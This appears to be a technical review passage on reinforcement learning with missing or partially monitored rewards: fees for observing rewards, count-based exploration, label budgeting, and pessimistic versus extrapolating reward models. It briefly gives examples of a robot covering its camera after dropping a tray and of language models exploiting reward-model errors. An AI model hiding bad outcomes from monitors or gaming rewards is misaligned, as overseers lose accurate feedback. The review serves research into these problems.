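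Paying for information is worthwhile if it is likely to improve later decisions by more than the fee. Suppose an agent knows that one option earns 0.6 per round on average. A second option gives a reward of 1 either 70 or 40 per cent of the time, and the agent considers both rates equally likely. Without more information, it should choose the first option, since the second is worth 0.55 on average. If it knew the second option's success rate, it would have a 50 per cent chance of gaining 0.1 per round, or 0.05 on average. Suppose it needs 30 observations to learn that rate, at a fee of 0.5 each. The fees come to 15, and choosing the second option 30 times loses another 1.5 on average. Learning the rate is therefore worthwhile only if more than 330 rounds remain afterwards.

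An agent that considers one observation at a time would never start observing rewards. After one success, its estimate for the second option would rise only from 0.55 to 0.59, so it would still prefer the first option and the observation would seem worthless. Two successes, however, would raise the estimate to 0.63 and change the decision. Krueger and colleagues therefore argue that the agent must consider the value of a whole series of observations. In a bandit problem, the best plan is to observe rewards for a number of rounds and then stop for good, because a round without an observation teaches the agent nothing and leaves less time to use any later information.

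Fees also increase the regret from choosing between options with similar average rewards. Telling two options apart takes roughly 1/Δ² observations, where Δ is the difference between their average rewards. In an ordinary bandit, each try of the worse option adds only Δ to the regret, but here each observation adds the full fee. In the worst case, regret therefore grows with the two-thirds power of the number of rounds instead of the square root. Over a million rounds, that means a regret of 10,000 instead of 1,000, before constant factors.

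When actions also change the state, some rewards are not worth asking to see. Krueger and colleagues give the example of the opening position in chess, which occurs once in every game, so its reward cannot affect any decision. They tested several rules for when to ask in small tasks over 4,096 episodes. Rules that estimated the value of each reward separately did better in a task with many unavoidable states. In a chain of ten states, rules that simulated whole plans for asking did better, and when the penalty for asking was high, never asking did remarkably well. They caution that these tests are not a rigorous comparison.

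*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) describes a contrasting task, Early Fork, in which every reward affects the value of the starting state. The agent should therefore ask for the reward everywhere.

### Exploring without optimism

Ordinary learners often explore optimistically, assuming that unfamiliar actions are highly rewarding. If an action's reward is lower than expected, the agent lowers its estimate and tries something else. This works only if the agent sees the reward. The optimistic agent in the corridor with two coins never does, because it already knows that pressing the button reduces its reward. A reward model doesn't solve the problem either, since it also learns from observed rewards.

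Parisi and colleagues separate exploration from estimates of reward. Their agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state, where the state includes the monitor's state. Taking the large coin with monitoring on and taking it with monitoring off therefore count as separate experiences. At each step, the method works as follows:

1. The agent finds the combination of state and action that it has tried least often and makes it the goal.
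2. It divides the logarithm of the number of steps so far by the number of times it has tried the goal.
3. If the result is above a fixed threshold, the agent heads for the goal. Otherwise it takes the action that it currently thinks is best.

The agent finds its way by learning a separate value table for each possible goal, with a reward of 1 for reaching that goal and 0 otherwise. The agent generates these rewards itself, so it always sees them. Because the logarithm grows slowly, the share of time spent exploring shrinks towards zero, but the agent never stops exploring. Parisi and colleagues prove that the agent eventually finds the best policy under the same three conditions as their earlier reward-model learner.

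The experiments compared the method with five alternatives, including optimism, in eight small environments with 100 runs each. In most environments, a large coin gave a reward of 1 and a small, distracting coin gave 0.1. The agent could always see its rewards in one version of each environment. In the other versions, one of five monitors controlled when it could see them. For example, one monitor imposed a penalty of 0.2 for each request to see a reward, and another required a correct sequence of actions that carried penalties. When every reward was visible and the environment was predictable, optimism learned fastest. When rewards were sometimes hidden, only the new method found the best policy in the large majority of runs. The exception was River Swim, where a current often pushes the agent back and the new method was not significantly better than the others.

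While learning in a 6 × 6 grid with a fee for each request, the agent saw about 7,500 rewards in 15,000 steps and paid about 1,500 in fees, although an episode can earn at most 1. The published scores don't include these fees because Parisi and colleagues tested the learned policies separately. The agent also never left its exploration phase. By the end, the threshold required about 960 tries of each of the 360 combinations, but 15,000 steps allow only about 40 each on average. Exploring this evenly would be impractical in a large task and dangerous wherever some actions do real harm. The method also relies on tables, and Parisi and colleagues leave larger, continuous problems for future work.

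Exploration does not correct for selective recording either. In River Swim, swimming right from the last position earns 1 about 60 per cent of the time and 0 otherwise. One of the monitors hides half of all positive rewards but no zeros, so the recorded average approaches 0.43 instead of 0.6, however often the agent returns. Swimming right is probably still the best policy here, but an alternative worth 0.5 would wrongly look better.

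### Choosing labels under a budget

Often the agent's behaviour has been recorded and only the scores are missing. *Which Rewards Matter?* (Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) examines which states an evaluator should score when the budget covers only some of them. The learner in the paper treats every unscored reward as zero, so the choice of states determines which rewards may be wrong. The paper tests rules for choosing states in six small tasks and four simplified Atari games. The table shows the average return over 100 runs in four of the small tasks, with half of the states scored. Higher returns are better.

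| Rule for choosing states | Graph | Tree | CliffWalk | TwoRooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common in the data | 7.2 | 15.4 | −165.9 | 0.2 |
| Common under the current policy | 7.6 | 16.4 | −86.7 | 0.2 |
| Common in the data or leading to high-value states | 7.1 | 16.1 | −132.7 | 0.2 |
| Uniformly at random | 6.0 | 13.2 | −1,235.8 | 0.7 |

Random choice did worst in three tasks and best in TwoRooms, where the agent must pass through a rarely visited doorway that the other rules tended to miss. Random choice may have done very poorly in CliffWalk because every step there carries a penalty, so an unscored state counted as zero would look better than any scored one.

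Chaudhari and colleagues also found that the best possible sets of labels covered states on the best route, states from which the agent could recover after leaving it, and penalties to avoid. Finding such a set by brute force is infeasible, because choosing 25 of 50 states allows about 10¹⁴ sets, which would take more than 100,000 years to test at 2,000 a minute. Adding one state at a time, always the one that improved the policy most, came close to the best result with at most 1,250 tests. But each test requires the policy's true return, which designers may not have if they are missing rewards.

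*Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (Zhang, Chaudhari and Castro da Silva, 2026) fits a reward model to the labels and uses it to fill in the missing rewards. The paper proves a bound on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one, assuming rewards and transitions are linear in known features. One part depends only on the recorded behaviour, so no choice of labels can reduce it. The other depends on how uncertain the reward model is about the situations the best policy would encounter.

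Nobody knows the best policy in advance, so the method, SURE, uses the current policy as a guide. It scores each unlabelled case by multiplying the model's uncertainty by a measure of how readily the case leads to high-value states. It starts with 64 random labels and repeatedly adds the 64 cases with the highest scores. The table shows the percentage of states that had to be labelled to reach 95 per cent of the return obtained with all rewards visible, averaged over 50 runs. The first two tasks are mazes, and in the third a simulated cheetah learns to run. IDRL is an earlier method that looks for labels that help distinguish between promising policies.

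| Task | SURE | IDRL | Reachability only | Uncertainty only | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 0.20 | 0.32 | 1.46 | 1.96 | 2.25 |
| Large maze | 0.15 | 0.64 | 2.51 | 2.79 | 2.88 |
| Cheetah | 0.71 | 6.18 | 4.10 | 2.49 | 7.06 |

In the large maze, SURE needed about 6,000 labels and random choice about 115,000. Choosing by uncertainty alone was hardly better than random choice there, because it requested labels for places that a good policy never visits. SURE's advantage depends on the target, however. To reach 80 per cent of the full return with the cheetah, SURE needed 0.30 per cent of the labels and random choice 0.36. SURE took about 20 times as much computation as random choice in the large maze. In all these tests, every requested label was available and correct, so the results don't show what happens when evaluators decline to score the most uncertain cases.

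### Does choosing by uncertainty create a new bias?

Labelling more of the cases a model is uncertain about biases the estimated success rate, because the labelled cases no longer represent the rest. Suppose a tester has no results for 100 rewrites, half in small projects and half in large ones. As before, 80 per cent of the small ones and 20 per cent of the large ones work. The tester's model is less certain about large projects, so the tester labels 30 of those and only 10 small ones. The labels then contain 6 + 8 = 14 successes in 40 cases, or 35 per cent, although the true rate is 50 per cent.

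If the tester picked at random within each group, weighting each label by the inverse of its selection probability corrects the bias. Large projects had a 60 per cent chance of a label and small ones 20 per cent, so the 6 labelled successes among large projects and 8 among small ones count as 6/0.6 + 8/0.2 = 50. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) points out that the correction can be exact because the selection method sets the probabilities. A reward model that takes project size into account can also avoid the bias without weights.

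Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, show that weighting removes the bias only if every case has some chance of selection. Always picking the highest-scoring cases breaks this condition. They suggest picking some cases at random, or making high-scoring cases more likely, but not certain, to be chosen. SURE picks the highest-scoring cases, so weighting cannot fully correct the bias in its later labels. Its scores also account for how common each case is in the data, but low-scoring cases still have no chance of selection. The 64 cases chosen at random and labelled at the start remain a fair sample, though a small one.

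Removing the bias doesn't always produce a better model. Farquhar and colleagues found that weighting improved linear regression but slightly harmed neural networks that classified images. A large network's training error tends to understate its true error because the network fits the training data too closely. Choosing difficult cases raises the estimate, so the two biases partly cancel out. They don't cancel out when developers test a finished model, and Farquhar and colleagues recommend weighting there. Designers can therefore train on targeted labels and set aside part of the budget for a random sample to test the model.

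Choosing cases to label by uncertainty can also direct labels away from the records that selection has biased. The original server log holds 50 fixes and 50 rewrites. Under a measure of uncertainty like SURE's, which depends on how many similar cases have labels, the two options would be equally uncertain. Under a measure that also used the spread of the results, the rewrite would be less uncertain, because its logged success rate of 0.8 has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points, compared with 6.9 for the fix. The tester would then collect more labels for the fix, although only the rewrite's estimate is wrong. A random audit of the lost cases avoids this mistake because it doesn't depend on the model's confidence.

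## What should an agent do where rewards can never be observed?

Audits and requests for labels help only if someone can supply the missing reward. An owner too polite to mention a broken vase will never score it, and a robot may have to work in a part of the house that no sensor covers. The robot still has to act, so it must assume something about the rewards it will never see. It can assume the worst, extrapolate from the rewards it has seen, or extrapolate cautiously by giving more weight to the lower predictions.

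### Assuming the worst

Kazemipour and colleagues describe an agent that can go left, up or right. Going right leads to a snake and going up leads to gold bars. Going left leads either to a snake or to a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the agent can never observe which. In one of their test tasks, a snake is worth −10, gold 0.1 and treasure 1. With these values, an agent that assumes the worst about going left goes up, because 0.1 is better than −10.

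In general, the agent applies this rule by setting every reward it can never observe to the lowest possible value and leaving the others unchanged. The best policy under the resulting reward function is the minimax-optimal policy. Lowering a reward never increases any policy's return, so this function is the worst case for every policy at once, and the agent can plan with it as in any other decision problem. If the agent can observe every reward, the minimax-optimal policy is the best policy.

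Sometimes designers know how unseen rewards are related. Suppose two doors each hide a reward between −10 and 1, and the two rewards add up to at least −9. An agent that always picks the same door might get −10 every time, but one that tosses a coin gets at least −4.5 on average. In this case, no single reward function is the worst for every policy. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that there is still a policy with the best worst-case return that depends only on the current state, and gives methods for computing it. The set of possible reward functions must be closed, bounded and convex, where convex means that any weighted average of two possible functions is also possible.

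An agent that assumes the worst can give up good options. If the treasure is on the left, the agent forgoes 0.9 each time it goes up. Going left is better on average if the chance of treasure is above about 92 per cent, but the minimax-optimal policy goes up even if that chance is 99 per cent.

The designers also need to know the lowest possible reward. If no reward can be negative, counting missing rewards as zero assumes the worst. This may help explain why *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) found that giving unlabelled data a reward of zero often worked well. But in the gridworlds with penalty cells, zero was an optimistic guess.

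### Finding out which rewards never appear

An agent usually doesn't know in advance which rewards it can never observe. If a reward appears in one of every twenty tries, the agent needs 59 tries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Until then, it cannot easily distinguish a rare reward from one that never appears. Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm, Monitored MBIE-EB (monitored model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus), deals with this in three ways:

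- **Bonuses for uncertainty.** The agent estimates the environment's rewards, the monitor's rewards and the transition probabilities from its experience. It adds a bonus for each, proportional to 1/√n after *n* observations, so unfamiliar actions look attractive. But if a reward never appears, its *n* stays at zero and its bonus never shrinks, so the agent would keep coming back for it.
- **Pessimism about unseen rewards.** If the agent has never seen the reward for an environment state and action, it replaces that reward's estimate and bonus with the lowest possible reward. With this rule alone, it could give up too early on a reward that appears once in twenty tries.
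- **A separate search.** In some episodes the agent sets the task aside and tries to observe rewards it has never seen. After *n* tries without seeing a reward, it takes 1 − e^(−β/n) as the highest plausible recording probability, where β sets the level of confidence. With β = 3, this is 26 per cent after 10 tries and 3 per cent after 100, so the agent gradually loses interest.

In the experiments, the number of search episodes could grow only logarithmically with the total number of episodes. The search therefore never stops, but it takes up a shrinking share of the agent's time. But with the chosen settings, nearly all of the first 1,460 or so episodes are search episodes.

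Kazemipour and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent's policy is close to minimax-optimal at all but a bounded number of steps. When rewards are rarely visible, the bound is proportional to the number of states, the number of actions and the maximum episode length, apart from logarithmic factors. Halving the smallest non-zero recording probability doubles the bound, and halving the acceptable shortfall multiplies it by eight. The bound also contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁵, which is 10 billion at the experiments' discount factor of 0.99, so it isn't a practical estimate of training time. They also prove that, for bandit problems, no algorithm can avoid the dependence on the recording probability. The guarantee compares worst-case returns, so it doesn't limit how much the agent loses if the unseen options are good.

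### Tests of the pessimistic agent

The main test, Bottleneck, is a gridworld with a snake, gold bars, a treasure chest and several cells whose rewards never appear. A button turns monitoring on, and the agent loses 0.2 in reward for each step it stays on. In one version the agent then sees all the remaining rewards, and in a harder version it sees each of them only 5 per cent of the time. Monitored MBIE-EB found the minimax-optimal policy in both. When the researchers specified in advance how the monitor worked, the algorithm needed about 30 per cent fewer steps in the harder version.

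They compared Monitored MBIE-EB with the count-based exploration method of Parisi and colleagues. That method gave each unseen reward a random starting estimate between −0.1 and 0.1, which never changed, so the agent kept visiting the unmonitored cells. When they set the starting estimates to −10, this agent also learned to avoid those cells, but more slowly than Monitored MBIE-EB.

When pessimism was removed from the algorithm, the agent visited the unmonitored cells endlessly. With pessimism but no separate search, the agent succeeded when monitoring always revealed the reward, but failed when monitoring revealed it only 5 per cent of the time.

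On 48 other benchmarks, Monitored MBIE-EB did significantly better than Parisi and colleagues' method in 43 and about equally well in 5. These results are evidence of efficient exploration, but they don't test pessimism, because every reward in those benchmarks was observable under some circumstances. Bottleneck does test pessimism, but under favourable conditions, because its unmonitored cells were worth −10, exactly the minimum that the agent assumed. If those cells had been harmless shortcuts to the treasure, the agent would still have avoided them.

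The algorithm also relies on counting visits, which is impractical in large problems. In the plant-watering task, the robot rarely meets the same state twice. If it treated each new state as unknown, it would expect the worst almost everywhere, even in a fully monitored room, so a robot in such a task has to extrapolate to some extent.

### Extrapolating from what the agent has seen

In Mohammedalamen and Bowling's half-room task, a robot waters plants on both sides of a room but sees rewards only on the left. The task is formally unsolvable, yet the robot learned to water the plants properly on both sides. A robot that assumed a reward of −1 for every step on the right would stay on the left and neglect half the plants.

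To measure how well the reward model extrapolates, Mohammedalamen and Bowling divide its mean squared error on unobserved rewards by its mean squared error on observed ones. A ratio much greater than 1 means that the model extrapolates wrongly to unmonitored states, which they call overgeneralisation. In the half-room the ratio was 1.004, and both errors were close to zero. After 5 to 7 million steps of training, however, performance declined on both sides, perhaps because the networks had become less able to learn.

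The next experiment added four cacti to the unmonitored side. Watering a cactus is worth −1, but the robot never observed this penalty. Its input coded ordinary plants as 1-1-0 and cacti as 0-1-1, so it could tell them apart, but it watered the cacti about as often as the ordinary plants on that side. A robot that counted missing rewards as zero watered neither kind.

In this experiment the error ratio was about 2.05 billion. The failure was real, but the ratio was this large mostly because the model was so accurate on the rewards it had seen. Suppose its mean squared error is 0.4 on unobserved rewards and 0.0000000002 on observed ones, which gives a ratio of 2 billion. If further training halves the error on observed rewards, the ratio doubles to 4 billion, although the robot treats the cacti exactly as before. The published margin of error, 6.83 × 10¹³, is more than 30,000 times the ratio.

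A ratio near 1 can also mislead, because a model that is equally wrong everywhere would produce the same ratio. The error on unobserved rewards is more informative, but the researchers could calculate it only because their simulation contained the true rewards. A designer with a real robot in an unmonitored room couldn't calculate either the ratio or the error.

Extrapolation is therefore justified only if unobserved rewards depend on visible features the same way observed ones do. This was true of plants on the two sides of the room but not of plants and cacti. The designers could not tell from the recorded rewards which case they were in. Extrapolation also weakened with distance in Kordi and colleagues' tests of language models.

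### Extrapolating with caution

A cautious agent still extrapolates, but assumes lower rewards where its predictions are uncertain. *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) does this by subtracting a multiple of the standard error from each predicted reward. With a multiple of 1.96, a prediction of 0.8 becomes about 0.6 if its standard error is 0.1, but about −1.2 if it is 1.

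The method was developed for brain implants that treat Parkinson's disease. The device records brain signals every second but a score for slowness of movement only every 120 seconds. The method's cautious estimate gets closer to the true reward as scores accumulate, whereas filling every gap with the lowest reward would leave a large error no matter how many scores arrived.

Zhu and colleagues' guarantee requires the labelled data to cover everything the best policy does. Using plain predictions requires the data to cover everything that any policy might do. Neither condition holds if the best policy depends on a kind of reward that never appears in the labelled data. They also assume that labelled and unlabelled steps follow the same reward function. This is plausible when a timer determines which steps get a score, but not when bad outcomes are less likely to get one.

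Mohammedalamen and Bowling instead measure uncertainty by disagreement among 500 reward models. They train all the models on monitored samples but start each with different random weights. In each of 50 rounds, the method draws ten models and averages the *k* lowest predictions. The robot then learns from the average over all rounds. Setting *k* = 10 gives ordinary averaging, and *k* = 1 is the most cautious setting.

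They tested the method in a simulated botanical garden. The monitored side had ordinary plants and cacti, and the unmonitored side also had novel plants with unfamiliar codes. The table shows how often the robot watered each kind per episode, averaged over 30 runs:

| Plant | One reward model | k = 10 | k = 5 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, monitored side | 3.28 | 4.78 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
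| Ordinary, unmonitored side | 4.13 | 5.45 | 4.83 | 4.77 |
| Novel, coded 1-0-0 | 4.01 | 1.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Novel, coded 1-1-1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The robots hardly ever watered the other three novel kinds. Mohammedalamen and Bowling suggest that the single model favoured the plant coded 1-0-0 because its code is the exact opposite of a cactus's, which made the plant look like a "super-plant".

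The most cautious robot watered this plant about a fifth as often as the robot with a single model. Ordinary averaging accounts for most of the reduction, from 4.01 to 1.23, and caution for the rest, from 1.23 to 0.75. The 4.01 figure is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.81 to 8.02. A drawback is that the most cautious setting also reduced the watering of ordinary plants by about 12 per cent on each side, compared with ordinary averaging.

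The robot became more hesitant about unfamiliar plants, but the experiment doesn't show that this was the right choice, because Mohammedalamen and Bowling don't report whether watering the novel plants was good or bad. The experiment also doesn't show that caution would have protected the unseen cacti, because this time there were cacti on the monitored side and the robot had seen the penalty for watering them.

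Caution helps only if the models disagree where they are wrong. If all 500 models had learned from ordinary plants that watering is good, and all predicted about +1 for a cactus, even the lowest prediction would be far from the true −1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves a related result for averages of reward models. As the number of models grows, their independent errors cancel out, but any shared error remains, and a language model trained on the average optimises the wrong reward.

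*Helping or Herding?* (2023) had already shown this limitation in experiments with language models. Combining several reward models made it harder for a language model to exploit their errors but did not fully prevent it, because all of them made similar mistakes. Groups of reward models that differed from the start of pretraining did better than groups that differed only in fine-tuning. The botanical garden's 500 models had different starting weights but learned from the same monitored side of the room.

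### Rewards that are missing because they are bad

Assuming the worst is more reasonable if people leave out rewards because those rewards are bad. In the house with the heirloom vase, this assumption correctly leads the robot to dust carefully. A reward model may do worse. Suppose the robot has often knocked cushions to the floor, for a recorded reward of 0. The model might also predict 0 for knocking over the vase, and other models trained on the same record might agree. They would disagree only if a broken vase looked different enough from anything in the record.

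The lowest possible reward must then come from outside the recorded data. Zhu and colleagues describe Yu and colleagues' method as filling gaps with the lowest reward estimated from the labelled data. If the robot's only recorded rewards were 1 for careful dusting and 2 for quick dusting, this rule would assign breaking the vase a reward of 1. The robot would keep breaking vases because the data included no outcome as bad as a broken vase.

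All these methods can fail if only some of the bad rewards are missing. One example is the test server, which loses the results of most failed rewrites. Based on its 50 logged outcomes for each option, the estimates are:

| Method | Small fix | Large rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Average of logged outcomes | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Average minus 1.96 standard errors | 0.46 | 0.69 |
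| Every missing outcome counted as a failure | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Monitored MBIE-EB assumes the worst about an action only when it has no recorded reward for it, so in the long run it would use the average of the logged outcomes, as a simple reward model would. Subtracting a margin for uncertainty slightly increases the rewrite's lead, because the rewrite's logged results vary less. The rewrite stays ahead even if the agent assumes the worst about every missing outcome.

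Whether pessimism helps can also depend on what the designers include in the agent's state. Suppose the robot that carries glasses covers the camera after every fall. If its state records only that a trip was quick, it never sees a bad reward for quick trips and prefers them to slow ones. If the state also records whether the tray fell, the robot has never seen a reward for a state with a fallen tray. A pessimistic robot then assumes a reward of −10 for each fall. It values a quick trip at its true average of 0.8 and a slow trip at 1, so it goes slowly.
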